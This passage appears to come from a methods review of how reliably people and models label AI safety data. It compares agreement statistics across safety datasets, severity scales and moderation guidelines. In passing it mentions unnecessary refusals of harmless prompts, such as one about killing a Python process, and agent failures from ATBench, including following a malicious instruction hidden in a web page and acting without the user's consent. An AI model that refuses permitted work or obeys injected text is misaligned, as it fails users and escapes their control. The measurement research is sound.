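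The workers also ranked different answers to the same question by how harmful they were. They agreed on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A rule accounted for some of this agreement. Each answer was already labelled safe or unsafe, and workers had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so two workers who saw the same labels had to agree on any pair with one safe and one unsafe answer. They probably agreed less than 60.91% of the time on the pairs they had to judge for themselves.

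Agreement was much higher when the requests were blatantly harmful. *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) has 100 prompts that almost any model should refuse, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb. Fifteen models answered each prompt twice, once with an added instruction to be careful and once without. Three trained annotators marked all 3,000 answers as safe or unsafe. They were unanimous on 92%, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.83. The researchers had revised the guidelines over several rounds and told the annotators to apply them instead of their own opinions. The prompts also made the task simple, because it is easy to tell bomb-making instructions from a refusal.

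In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used harder material, including disguised harmful requests and innocent prompts that look dangerous. Three annotators labelled each of 1,725 prompt-response pairs and could also answer "unsure". Fleiss's kappa for whether the response was harmful was 0.50.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) reports the same kappa for an audit of a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Crowdworkers had compared pairs of model answers and picked the less harmful one in each pair. The auditors labelled about 4,200 of the preferred answers as acceptable, unhelpful (harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible reply) or harmful. They labelled 43.7% harmful, so the crowdworkers had often picked the better of two bad answers. A preference between two answers therefore can't replace a label of safe or harmful.

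To check consistency, the auditors had two people label the same 400 conversations, and Cohen's kappa was 0.50. The first annotator's totals imply a raw agreement of about 70%. The second annotator's printed totals add up to 413, so at least one of those totals is wrong. The paper quotes two of the disagreements. The first was over a model's reply that it would not support the Black Lives Matter movement because it wanted the movement to be less confrontational. One annotator labelled this reply harmful and the other acceptable. The second was over a reply that misunderstood a question about "the gayest thing" the model had seen, which one annotator labelled harmful and the other unhelpful. Merging "acceptable" and "unhelpful" into "harmless" would resolve neither disagreement, though two examples can't show how common such disagreements were.

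*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of about 74% but doesn't specify which labels this covers. Twelve annotators labelled conversations using 13 categories of harm, "safe" and "needs caution", with at least three annotators for each conversation. If the 74% refers to the full list of fine labels, the published totals for each label imply a kappa of about 0.68, which is fairly reliable. If it refers only to the coarse distinction between safe and everything else, kappa is about 0.45, which is rather unreliable.

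The "needs caution" label is for ambiguous cases and covers about 13% of the dataset. Anyone who wants just two labels has to count these cases as either safe or unsafe. In the test set, 53% of the conversations are unsafe if "needs caution" counts as safe, and 66% if it counts as unsafe.

The lowest agreement comes from *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a dataset about disability. Three models answered 175 prompts, some hostile and others everyday questions, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. The four annotators had expertise in areas such as accessibility and AI testing, and between them had experience of several kinds of disability. Two of them labelled each of the 525 answers as harmful or safe, and Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31.

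The two annotators disagreed about 143 answers (27%). The paper's percentages imply that both marked 67 answers as harmful and 315 as safe, so they agreed on only 32% of the 210 answers that at least one of them marked as harmful. A fifth person ruled on the disputed answers and marked 57 of them as harmful, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. Marking every disputed answer as safe would have given a rate of 13%, and marking them all as harmful would have given 40%.

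The table reports these results using the same two measures as far as possible. "About" marks values calculated from the published figures but not stated in the papers.

| Dataset | Annotators per output | Options | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests, Vidgen and colleagues | 3 trained annotators | Unsafe or not | About 94% | 0.83 |
| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | 3.34 crowdworkers on average | Safe or unsafe, from 14 yes-no answers | 82% | About 0.63 |
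| WildGuard, Rao and colleagues | 3 annotators | Harmful, not harmful or unsure | – | 0.50 |
| Audit of Anthropic's data, Chehbouni and colleagues | 2 annotators | Acceptable, unhelpful or harmful | About 70% | 0.50 |
| Aegis, Ghosh and colleagues | At least 3 from a team of 12 | 13 harms, safe or needs caution | 74% | About 0.45 or 0.68 |
| DisaBench, Kim and colleagues | 2 people with relevant expertise | Harmful or safe | 73% | 0.31 |

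The highest and lowest kappas both come from annotators choosing between only two labels. Two-way labelling can therefore be very reliable or quite unreliable, depending on the outputs and the annotators.

None of the agreement figures from these datasets isolates the effect of finer labels. Brown and colleagues came close to isolating it for word senses because their annotators labelled the same sentences with coarse senses and with fine ones. An equivalent test would have one group of annotators label a set of outputs as safe or harmful, and a second group with the same training label those outputs by type of harm. None of the figures comes from such a test, or from comparing agreement on the same harm labels before and after merging.

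### Finer questions about the same outputs

Some teams asked the same annotators more than one question about each item. The material and the annotators' training are then the same for every question, so any difference in agreement comes from the questions or from how common each answer is.

Rao and colleagues' annotators also marked whether each response refused the request and whether the prompt was harmful. Kappa was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harmfulness and 0.50 for response harmfulness. Refusal is a separate aspect of the exchange, not a type of harm. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), a helpful answer and an unnecessary refusal are both harmless.

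Rao and colleagues also compared GPT-4's labels with the annotators' majority vote on 500 other items. The two matched on 95% of items for refusal, 92% for harmful prompts and 82% for harmful responses. Harmful responses were rarer than refusals, and that alone might explain why kappa was lower for harm. But rarity tends to raise raw agreement, so it can't explain why raw agreement was lowest for harmful responses.

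A refusal is usually clear from the model's wording, but the reason for it is harder to identify. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), researchers labelled responses from Meta's Llama 2 and tried to separate ordinary refusals from "harmful" ones, in which the model misinterpreted the prompt as dangerous. For example, a model might interpret a prompt about boarding a plane as violent. Most of the annotators' discussions were about this distinction, and the researchers decided they needed several rounds of labelling.

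Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Do-Not-Answer*, asked for both a coarse and a fine label on each output. They collected 5,634 answers from six models to questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. Three annotators independently marked each answer as harmful or safe and chose one of six kinds of response:

- declining to help
- disputing the question's assumptions
- presenting both sides
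- giving general advice with a disclaimer
- being unable to answer or unsure
- doing what the user asked

The annotators then discussed their disagreements until they settled on a final label, so the final labels don't record how often they had differed.

In the final labels, the first five kinds of response are generally safe and the sixth is harmful. Wang and colleagues found 26 exceptions among the answers of the two models with the largest number of harmful answers. Some answers began by declining to help and then gave harmful advice. Others agreed to help but contained nothing harmful, as when a model said it would be happy to interpret a user's blood test. These exceptions are a tiny share of all the answers, but only 193 answers were harmful in total, so deriving the coarse label from the fine one would mislabel a noticeable share of the harmful cases.

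Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the answers using the annotators' guidelines. It matched the final labels 98.4% of the time on whether an answer was harmful or safe, and 91.3% of the time on which of six kinds of response it was. Only 3.4% of answers were harmful, so chance agreement on the first label was about 93% and kappa was about 0.76. At least three of the six kinds of response were common, so chance agreement on the second label was much lower and kappa was probably above 0.8. Corrected for chance, GPT-4's agreement with people was at least as high on the six-way choice as on the two-way one. Two people might not show the same pattern, but the result shows that comparing raw agreement on a rare coarse label with raw agreement on a balanced fine one can be misleading.

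The DisaBench annotators answered several finer questions about the prompts rather than the models' answers. All four rated every prompt, and Kim and colleagues measured agreement with alpha, which works much like kappa. Alpha was 0.858 for the type of disability and 0.632 for how harmful the prompt was on a scale from 1 to 5. Three further severity ratings had alphas between 0.43 and 0.56.

Type of disability is a fine label that people can apply reliably, probably because many prompts name the disability or describe it. Annotators only have to recognise what the text is about. To say whether a model's answer is harmful, they have to imagine its effect on a reader, and that is the question on which the same team's kappa was 0.31. (An alpha for types of disability and a kappa for two labels aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 0.858 and 0.31 is large.)

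DisaBench also has 12 categories of harm, such as stereotyping, pity and erasure (ignoring a disability when it matters). The team fixed each prompt's category when writing it, rather than having annotators choose one, so there is no measure of how well people can tell the categories apart. Kim and colleagues do report how much annotators agreed, within each category, on whether the answers were harmful. Kappa was 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure, and highest for physical harm and stereotyping.

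The kappa for pity is based on only 33 answers. Two other categories had the highest rate of dispute, 33%, so annotators must have agreed on about two-thirds or more of the pity answers. The very low kappa may partly reflect how few of those answers anyone considered harmful.

Kim and colleagues believe that annotators disagreed over pity and erasure because disabled people themselves disagree about them, not because the guidelines were vague. They argue that the same guidelines led to good agreement on physical harm and stereotyping. But guidelines can be clear about one harm and vague about another. A better test would be to rewrite the definition of pity and have people label the answers again.

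### Labelling what went wrong in an agent's work

The most detailed labels describe the behaviour of AI agents, models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as search engines or email. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, generated 1,000 records of agents at work, of which 503 are safe and 497 unsafe. Each unsafe record has three more labels:

- **The source of the risk**, with eight options, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.
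- **The type of failure**, with 14 options, such as taking an important action without asking the user first.
- **The real-world harm**, with ten options, such as losing money or exposing private data.

Three graduate students who had done research on agent safety independently labelled 50 of the unsafe records, and the researchers compared their choices with the final labels. The table also shows how many labels changed in an earlier audit and how well the best model did.

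| | Source of risk | Type of failure | Real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Students' match with the final labels | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| Final labels that differ from the original ones | 12.9% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Best model's match with the final labels | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |

The students' scores measure agreement with a reference label, so agreement between two students was probably lower. If their errors were independent, two students would agree on about 72% of the sources and harms but 46% of the failures.

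All three students did worst on the type of failure. Li and colleagues blame categories that are close in meaning. For instance, an agent that chooses a malicious tool may also have acted without the user's permission, and annotators can pick only the failure most central to what went wrong. In one record, the final label was "choosing malicious tools", but all four models in the example picked broader categories, such as the one for unconfirmed actions. Palmer and colleagues found the same problem with WordNet's senses of "develop", where one sense included another. The longer list of options is unlikely to be the main reason for the students' worse results, since they did as well with ten harms as with eight sources.

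The 14 failures belong to two families, unsafe actions and unsafe text. Merging the labels into these families would settle a dispute over whether an agent chose a malicious tool or acted without permission, since both are unsafe actions. It would also hide whether the developer needs to fix how the agent chooses tools or how it asks for permission.

In the audit, five reviewers checked all 1,000 records before the dataset's release, with two reviewers for each record. They changed the safe or unsafe label on only five records, but they changed at least one finer label on 129, or 26%, of the unsafe records. At first sight, this suggests that coarse labels are far more reliable than fine ones.

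This evidence is weaker than it looks. The program that generated the records was designed to make each one either safe or unsafe, and it built matched pairs in which the agent handled a risk well or badly. The reviewers also checked existing labels instead of choosing their own. They changed about as many source labels as failure labels, although the students found failures much harder to label, so reviewers evidently accept many labels that they might not have chosen themselves. The students' work provides no evidence about agreement on the coarse label, because all 50 of their records were unsafe and they never had to choose between safe and unsafe.

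Identifying the type of failure was also the hardest task for the models. A small model trained on records of this kind scored highest, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 13.5%. Choosing at random among the 14 options would give about 7%. Li and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to ambiguous categories, but even the least accurate student matched 60% of the labels, so most of the models' errors must have another cause.

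ATBench also shows that comparisons between datasets can be misleading. The students matched 84.7% of the reference labels for ten types of harm, while DisaBench's annotators agreed on 73% of answers with only two labels. These figures do not show that people find ten labels easier than two, because the students labelled generated records already known to be unsafe, and the score compared their labels with a reference label rather than with one another's.

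### Fourteen questions instead of one

BeaverTails comes closest to a before-and-after test, and its result goes against the lesson from word senses. At first, workers judged in a single step whether an answer was safe, and ranked the answers at the same time. Ji and colleagues rejected every batch of labels from the first two weeks. Workers and researchers disagreed about whether a factually wrong answer counts as harmful, and about how a model should discuss subjects such as gun control.

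The researchers then replaced the single judgement with the 14 categories and moved the ranking to a separate stage. In quality checks, the workers' agreement with the research team rose by about 15%. Over two months, it climbed from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers say a series of yes-no questions helped the workers understand what the team wanted.

The finer questions may not be the only reason agreement rose. The researchers changed two things at once, and the workers were also gaining practice and sending in questions almost daily. The researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample from it, which also raised agreement. These figures measure how often workers agreed with the research team, not with one another.

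Still, narrow questions could help here, even though narrow senses did not help with words, because a worker deciding whether an answer is "safe" must otherwise work out what the word covers. The 14 categories spell this out. The privacy guidelines, for example, allow reasonable public information about famous people, such as how many children Bill Gates has. As in the earlier calculation, a mistaken yes in any category makes the whole answer unsafe, but in BeaverTails the combined effect of the changes was clearly positive.

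Ji and colleagues report how often workers agreed on the final label, but not how often they agreed on each category. These rates could differ considerably because some categories overlap (the correlation between hate speech and discrimination is 0.41). The released data contains about three sets of answers for each pair, so other researchers could measure agreement on the 14 categories, then merge categories in different ways and see how many disagreements remain.

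## Severity scales, in labelling and in training

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally serious. This works for harm categories, where confusing fraud with harassment is no worse than confusing fraud with self-harm, but not for a severity scale, where some disagreements are smaller than others. The order of the grades also limits how a developer can merge them. There are seven ways to sort four unordered categories into two groups, but only three places to cut a four-step scale in two.

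### Weighted kappa and cut-offs

Suppose two annotators grade 100 outputs, each uses every grade 25 times, and they never differ by more than one step:

| | Second: safe | Second: low | Second: medium | Second: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: safe | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| First: low | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| First: medium | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| First: high | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 60 outputs. Chance agreement is 25%, so plain kappa is 0.47. *Weighted kappa* gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with its distance:

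weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty can be the number of steps (linear weights) or its square (quadratic weights). With quadratic weights, the penalty for a three-step disagreement is nine times that for a one-step disagreement. In the table, 40 of the 100 outputs have a one-step disagreement and the rest have none, so the average penalty is 0.4 with either weighting. Annotators who chose grades at random would have an average penalty of 1.25 (linear) or 2.5 (quadratic). Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.4/1.25 = 0.68 with linear weights and 1 − 0.4/2.5 = 0.84 with quadratic weights.

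If all 40 disagreements were instead between "safe" and "high", raw agreement would still be 60% and plain kappa 0.47. But weighted kappa would fall to 0.04 with linear weights and −0.44 with quadratic weights.

When a severity scale is merged into two labels, annotators who chose adjacent grades still disagree only if the cut-off falls between those grades. In the table, the annotators disagree on 10 outputs (kappa 0.73) if the cut-off is either just above "safe" or just below "high", and on 20 (kappa 0.60) if it is in the middle. If one annotator chose "safe" and the other "high", they disagree wherever the cut-off falls.

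Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, which usually makes it higher than plain kappa, so the two aren't comparable. The rise from 0.47 to 0.84 in the table doesn't reflect better work by the annotators.

### Agreement on severity, and what severity means

*BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) grades model responses from 0 (safe) to 4, with separate definitions for each of 11 topics. If a user asks how to build a bomb, a refusal is level 0. A discussion of why bombs are illegal is roughly level 1, a general outline of the process is level 2, detailed steps are level 3, and instructions with encouragement and links to suppliers are level 4.

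Six annotators graded 200 responses, with at least three annotators per response. Fleiss's kappa was 0.53. The ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.67 on the same labels. The difference suggests that many of the disagreements were small. The ordinal figure is close to the alpha of 0.63 for DisaBench's five-step ratings of prompts.

Yin and colleagues point out that their agreement is comparable to published figures for two-way safety labels, and WildGuard's annotators reached an agreement of only 0.50 on whether a response was harmful. But the BingoGuard responses were probably easier to grade than ordinary ones, because models had rewritten each response to fit a particular level and human reviewers had thrown out those that didn't fit.

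The cut-off also matters at the bottom of the scale. For hate speech, level 1 includes official statistics and factual news coverage. Six existing models flagged 7% to 21% of the level 1 responses in the test set as unsafe, compared with 73% to 94% at level 3. Yin and colleagues left level 1 out when they trained their own classifier to separate safe from unsafe responses. Including it had improved results on their own test but lowered them on other benchmarks, possibly because other developers' policies treat such responses as safe.

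*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from the team behind BeaverTails, defines severity differently. It grades harm as minor, moderate or severe by how many people it affects and who would have to deal with it. Minor harm needs only simple personal measures. Moderate harm needs a government or professional agency and can include an individual's death. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources.

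In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database, and the model suggests emails that trick staff into installing malware. The answer gives little detail, but it is labelled "severe" because of what is at stake. On Yin and colleagues' scale, the lack of detail would count towards a lower level and the government target towards a higher one. Two teams using different scales could therefore grade this answer differently even if neither made a mistake.

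OpenAI's scale in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* covers likelihood as well as severity. A reasoning model grades the potential harm of each response as negligible, low, moderate or high, and a moderate harm that is unlikely to happen counts as low. OpenAI used the grades to show that a new training method made the remaining unsafe responses less harmful, which it couldn't have shown by counting unsafe responses.

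Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82% to 88% between groups such as crowdworkers, quality controllers and researchers, but they don't give a separate figure for severity. The crowdworkers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 before they decided, so their 82% agreement with GPT-4 is not independent. A classifier trained on the data had an F1 of 0.93 for separating safe from unsafe outputs, but 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate and 0.67 for severe. Minor harm was rare in the test data, which probably explains part of its low score.

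### Difficult prompts on a four-step scale

The AIMS dataset in *Paved with True Intents* covers prompts rather than outputs, and its four-step scale measures certainty, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". To find hard cases, the researchers trained three small classifiers on part of the WildGuard data and kept prompts from the rest to which the classifiers gave, on average, a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. About 70% of these prompts were adversarial, meaning they used devices such as role-play to disguise a request.

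Six university students labelled the prompts, after practising on a shared set of 30. The guidelines did not define the two middle steps, so the students used their own judgement about where certainty ended. They also wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to get, such as "Get a script for a comedy sketch about refugees". After the researchers removed unusable entries, 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts remained.

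More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts, which gave 945 pairs of labels. Both students chose "completely harmful" in 23.9% of pairs and "completely safe" in 15.6%. Most disagreements were between neighbouring steps. When the researchers reduced the scale to safe and harmful, Cohen's kappa was 0.55.

The researchers say students mostly disagreed between neighbouring steps rather than across the boundary between safe and harmful. But the two middle steps, "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful", are neighbours on opposite sides of that boundary. Unless one label was much more common than the other, a kappa of 0.55 means the students disagreed on safe versus harmful in about a fifth of pairs. Without a kappa for the four steps, it isn't clear how much merging them helped.

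The students' two-way labels matched the original WildGuard labels on 72.5% of prompts. They changed 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Among adversarial prompts, 18.7% changed from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of other prompts. The students may have recognised disguised harmful requests that the original labelling missed, but the selection also favoured prompts with doubtful labels.

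The researchers tested which labels were more useful by training the same classifier on the same prompts with different labels. A large model wrote reasoning that led to each label, and a smaller model learned to produce both the reasoning and the label.

| Training labels | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Original WildGuard labels | 0.800 |
| Students' labels, safe or harmful | 0.811 |
| Students' labels and written intents | 0.822 |

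The classifier therefore did better when trained on labels with only moderate agreement than on the labels they replaced, though each gain is small. For two other classifiers in the same study, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.012 either side of the mean, so a difference of 0.011 could be chance. The classifier also trained on two-way labels, so the improvement can't come from the four-step scale.

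The evidence for the written intents is stronger. The researchers repeated the training with 12 combinations of large and small models, and intents improved the results in nine of them, although in three of those nine, intents written by a model worked better than the students'. In a separate experiment, they trained a model by rewarding it for correct labels, which gave a mean F1 of 0.818. When they also rewarded it for describing the user's intent as the students had, mean F1 rose to 0.836, higher than any other system they tested, including GPT-5.4 at 0.815.

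A written intent is about as fine as a label can be. Two students would almost never write the same sentence, and their sentences had an average similarity of 0.62, where identical sentences score 1. The sentences still helped the classifier learn.

### How a less reliable label can teach more

The table of 100 outputs shows why this is possible. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off in the middle, so that "medium" and "high" both become "harmful". The annotators then agree on 80% of outputs instead of 60%. But the second annotator chose "medium" or "high" every time the first chose "high", and only 60% of the time when the first chose "medium".

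Merging replaces these two signals with a single label that the second annotator supports 80% of the time. A classifier trained on the merged labels learns to treat clear and borderline cases alike. One trained on the four grades can learn that "medium" outputs lie near the cut-off, even though the annotators often disagree on the exact grade, because random errors between neighbouring grades largely cancel out over thousands of examples.

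This only works if the grades carry information about severity. If one annotator never used "high" and another used it for everything unpleasant, the classifier would partly learn which annotator had labelled each output.

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from graded labels. Its dataset has 1.5 million examples for models that handle images as well as text. Three guard models, rather than people, labelled each request and response, and the researchers mapped the 12 possible combinations of verdicts to five levels. Examples that all three models labelled safe went at one end of the scale, those that all three labelled unsafe went at the other, and disputed examples went into the three levels in between.

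The researchers tested the order against existing datasets with safe and unsafe labels. From the lowest level to the highest, 7%, 30%, 49%, 77% and 97% of responses were labelled unsafe. The levels are therefore in a sensible order, but they measure how likely a response is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm is. A mild insult that all three models flag would be at the top of the scale, while dangerous chemistry advice that only one model flags would be lower down.

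Wang and colleagues then trained classifiers of three sizes in several ways and averaged F1 over 11 tests:

| Training method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Two labels | 0.68 |
| Five labels | 0.78–0.79 |
| Five labels, with a risk score that uses their order | 0.80–0.81 |

Using five labels instead of two appears to add about 10 points, but Wang and colleagues made the two-label version by discarding the three middle levels, not by merging them. The two-label classifier therefore trained only on examples that all the guard models agreed about, and never saw a borderline case. The missing borderline examples could explain much of the gap. The smaller amount of data is probably not the main cause, because halving the full dataset made little difference to the scores. A fairer test would train two classifiers on all the examples, one with five labels and one with those labels merged into two at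 a fixed cut-off.

The risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, also let the researchers choose a separate cut-off for each benchmark, ranging from 20 to 65. A classifier that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe" can't be adjusted in this way for stricter or more lenient policies.

Five annotators graded 600 examples on the same five-step scale, and their most common grade matched the dataset's label only 52.5% of the time. It was within one step 83.8% of the time, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.73. The largest classifier trained on the labels agreed with the human grades more closely than the labels did. It matched them 59.8% of the time and came within one step 91.7% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.81. Much of the error in the labels was evidently noise that the classifier did not copy.

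In *BingoGuard*, which offers a cleaner comparison, graded labels made almost no difference. When Yin and colleagues removed the severity task from training, average F1 for safe against unsafe responses rose slightly, from 0.841 to 0.845. On their own test set, the share of harmful responses caught fell from 79.2% to 78.9%. A smaller model did slightly better on both measures without the severity task. The abstract nevertheless says that severity levels significantly improve detection. This is a weak test of graded labels, however, because only 2,600 of the 54,897 training examples had them.

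A classifier trained only on the 2,600 graded examples had a macro F1 of 0.69 across the severity levels, and adding the examples labelled safe or unsafe raised it to 0.78. Coarse labels can therefore help a model learn fine ones, at least when the coarse ones are far more numerous.

A developer can't simply use a two-way classifier's confidence as a measure of severity. On harmful responses, Meta's Llama Guard 3 gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 at all four severity levels. The BingoGuard test set has 279 prompts with several responses of different severity. Llama Guard 3 ranked the responses in the wrong order for 56 of those prompts, and BingoGuard itself did so for 80.

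### Middle labels in use

Some guard models have only one level between safe and unsafe. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team uses the label "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application's policy. A developer can move the cut-off without retraining the model by counting these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The team had few examples of controversial content, so it used differences between classifiers to label more. It split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples to make one strict and the other lenient. Each pair then labelled the other half. If the two classifiers gave an example different labels, the team marked it "controversial".

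To test the new label, the team trained one version of the model with it and one without. The averages below are calculated from the team's results on seven benchmarks for prompts and seven for responses.

| F1 | Two labels | Three labels, strict mode | Three labels, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 0.711 | 0.662 | 0.809 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 0.702 | 0.679 | 0.802 |
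| Aegis (prompts) | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.753 |
| Average, all prompt benchmarks | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.851 |
| Average, all response benchmarks | 0.822 | 0.831 | 0.811 |

On prompts, neither mode beats the two-label model on average. The benefit appears only if one picks the better mode for each benchmark, which raises the average to 0.894. Qwen3Guard's headline scores use this method, which gives it an advantage over rivals with a fixed cut-off. A company that knows its policy can choose a mode fairly by testing both on a sample of its own labelled data.

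The gain is much smaller for responses. Picking the better mode each time gives an average of 0.834, compared with 0.822 for the two-label model. The Qwen team also found that benchmarks disagree less about responses than about prompts. It suggests this is because some developers let borderline prompts through and rely on the model to answer safely, while others block them at the start.

A middle label can also combine cases that call for different treatment. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, a model spreads its judgement over five steps from safe (0) to harmful (1), and any output with an average from 0.33 to 0.66 is labelled "sensitive". The average is 0.5 both when the model is certain that an output is moderately sensitive and when it is evenly split between "safe" and "harmful". A developer might reasonably show the first output with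 a warning and send the second to a human reviewer, but both have the same label.

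## How detailed written definitions change agreement

A label can be coarse or fine regardless of how detailed its definition is. "Is this harassment?" is a coarse yes-or-no question, but the instructions for answering it might be one sentence or 300 lines long. The word-sense experiments often changed both at once. The linguists behind OntoNotes merged senses and rewrote the definitions, while the Senseval lexicographers reached high agreement on fine senses with the help of long entries and many examples. Platforms also write long rules for coarse decisions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four social networks' moderation policies, which ranged from 3,014 at Bluesky to 26,298 at Meta.

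### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to instruct annotators. In *descriptive* labelling, annotators give their own view, while in *prescriptive* labelling they apply written rules whether or not they agree with them. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, and a company that wants a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. Vidgen and colleagues chose prescriptive labelling for SimpleSafetyTests.

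When annotators disagree in descriptive labelling, they may hold different views, which is what the researcher wanted to record. Kappa then measures, at best, how subjective the question is, and a low value doesn't mean the labels are bad. In prescriptive labelling, a disagreement means that an annotator misapplied the rules, or that the rules are unclear or don't cover the case, and someone should fix the problem.

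Röttger and colleagues compared the two approaches by asking 60 crowd workers whether the same 200 tweets were hateful. One group of 20 gave their personal opinions. A second group saw a definition of hate speech as content that is abusive and targets a protected group or its members. A third had detailed guidelines.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
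| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

All three groups had the same two labels, so merging labels can't explain the difference. The balance of labels doesn't explain it either, since the figures imply that the more common label made up roughly 80% of the labels in every group.

The guidelines may not be the only cause of the higher agreement. The researchers also told the third group, but not the second, to disregard their own feelings. They had picked only tweets on which earlier annotators had split two to one, and guidelines would probably raise agreement less on tweets that nearly everyone judges the same way.

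In an earlier experiment, a short definition also failed to improve agreement. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked 56 people about German tweets on refugees and showed 25 of them Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups, and was not consistently higher with the definition. The definition did affect people's opinions, as those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group.

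Adding words to a definition isn't enough to raise agreement if they don't settle any new questions about what it covers. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 people rate news articles for four kinds of bias. For each kind, the researchers defined three different concepts, each in a short version and a long version that added explanations and examples without changing the meaning. Agreement (alpha) was 0.40 with long definitions and 0.35 with short ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

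Changing the concept had a clearer effect. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating for linguistic bias was 3.77 when the definition was about biased word choice and 2.97 when it was about demeaning labels. But participants responded to a statement that began "In my opinion", which may have encouraged them to rely less on the definition. Detailed guidelines probably help most when they specify how to label cases that annotators would otherwise disagree on, and when annotators know they must follow them.

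### Rule documents for three kinds of harm

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, call their rule documents *constitutions*. Each covers one category of harm, and the one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Under its rules, a conversation is harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The document also has boundary rulings, worked examples and a list of edge cases.

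A person decides what the category should cover, and an AI model drafts the written definition. Models from different companies then apply the definition to real conversations. When they disagree, a model finds the passage that caused the disagreement and suggests a correction for a person to review.

Four people and several models used the finished documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The table shows how often three people, or three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), did not all agree. The figures are for the intent label, which describes what the user was trying to do, not how harmful a model's output was.

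| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 | Approximate number of conversations (people, models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 | 118, 33 |
| Harassment | 43 | 38 | 17, 15 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 | 9, 5 |

The models were unanimous more often in all three categories, but the difference is large only for non-violent crime. For harassment and hate speech, it is just a few conversations.

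Non-violent crime is also the broadest category, covering copyright infringement, drug manufacture, hacking and more. People did not agree on it most, so broad labels are not always easier. Berlin and Swanda argue that one sentence can define hate speech, because it has to target a protected characteristic, but that a paragraph can't settle which offences count as non-violent crime. Annotators still have to decide where a broad category ends, and a category with many parts has more borderline cases.

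In this sample, however, one type of request probably accounts for most of the disagreement. About 100 of the conversations were questions like "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?", and only one of the four people labelled them as non-violent crime. If that person was among the three in the table, these questions make up about 100 of the 118 disputed conversations. Without them, the rate would be about 62 per 1,000, not far above the rate for harassment.

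Berlin and Swanda blame the annotators, because the document lists piracy as a covered offence. But they also mention that, under the same document, "How do people pirate software?" is a request for information, which doesn't count as harmful intent. Someone who read both passages could reasonably hesitate over the movie question.

The low rates for the other two categories also partly reflect how rarely those categories came up. Judging by the paper's error rates, people labelled about 40 of the 392 conversations as harassment. They disagreed about 17, which is probably at least 30% of those that anyone had flagged as harassment. The results therefore show that a coarse label can produce a lot of disagreement, but not that people find narrow categories easier.

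### Two annotator errors, and the effect of training

The majority of the three people and the majority of the three models gave different intent labels in 91 cases. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three possible causes of a mismatch: the model misapplied a clear rule, the rules don't make the relevant distinction, or the human label is ambiguous or inconsistent with the rules. Berlin and Swanda reviewed all 91 cases and found two errors that people made repeatedly.

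Annotators sometimes treated the categories as alternatives, although each category needed its own yes-or-no answer. They would put a conversation under a related category, such as financial harm, and then answer "no" for non-violent crime. In one similar case, a user asked for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs. Two of the four annotators did not label it as harassment, probably because they thought of it as hate speech. Either merging the two categories or asking about each one separately would remove this disagreement.

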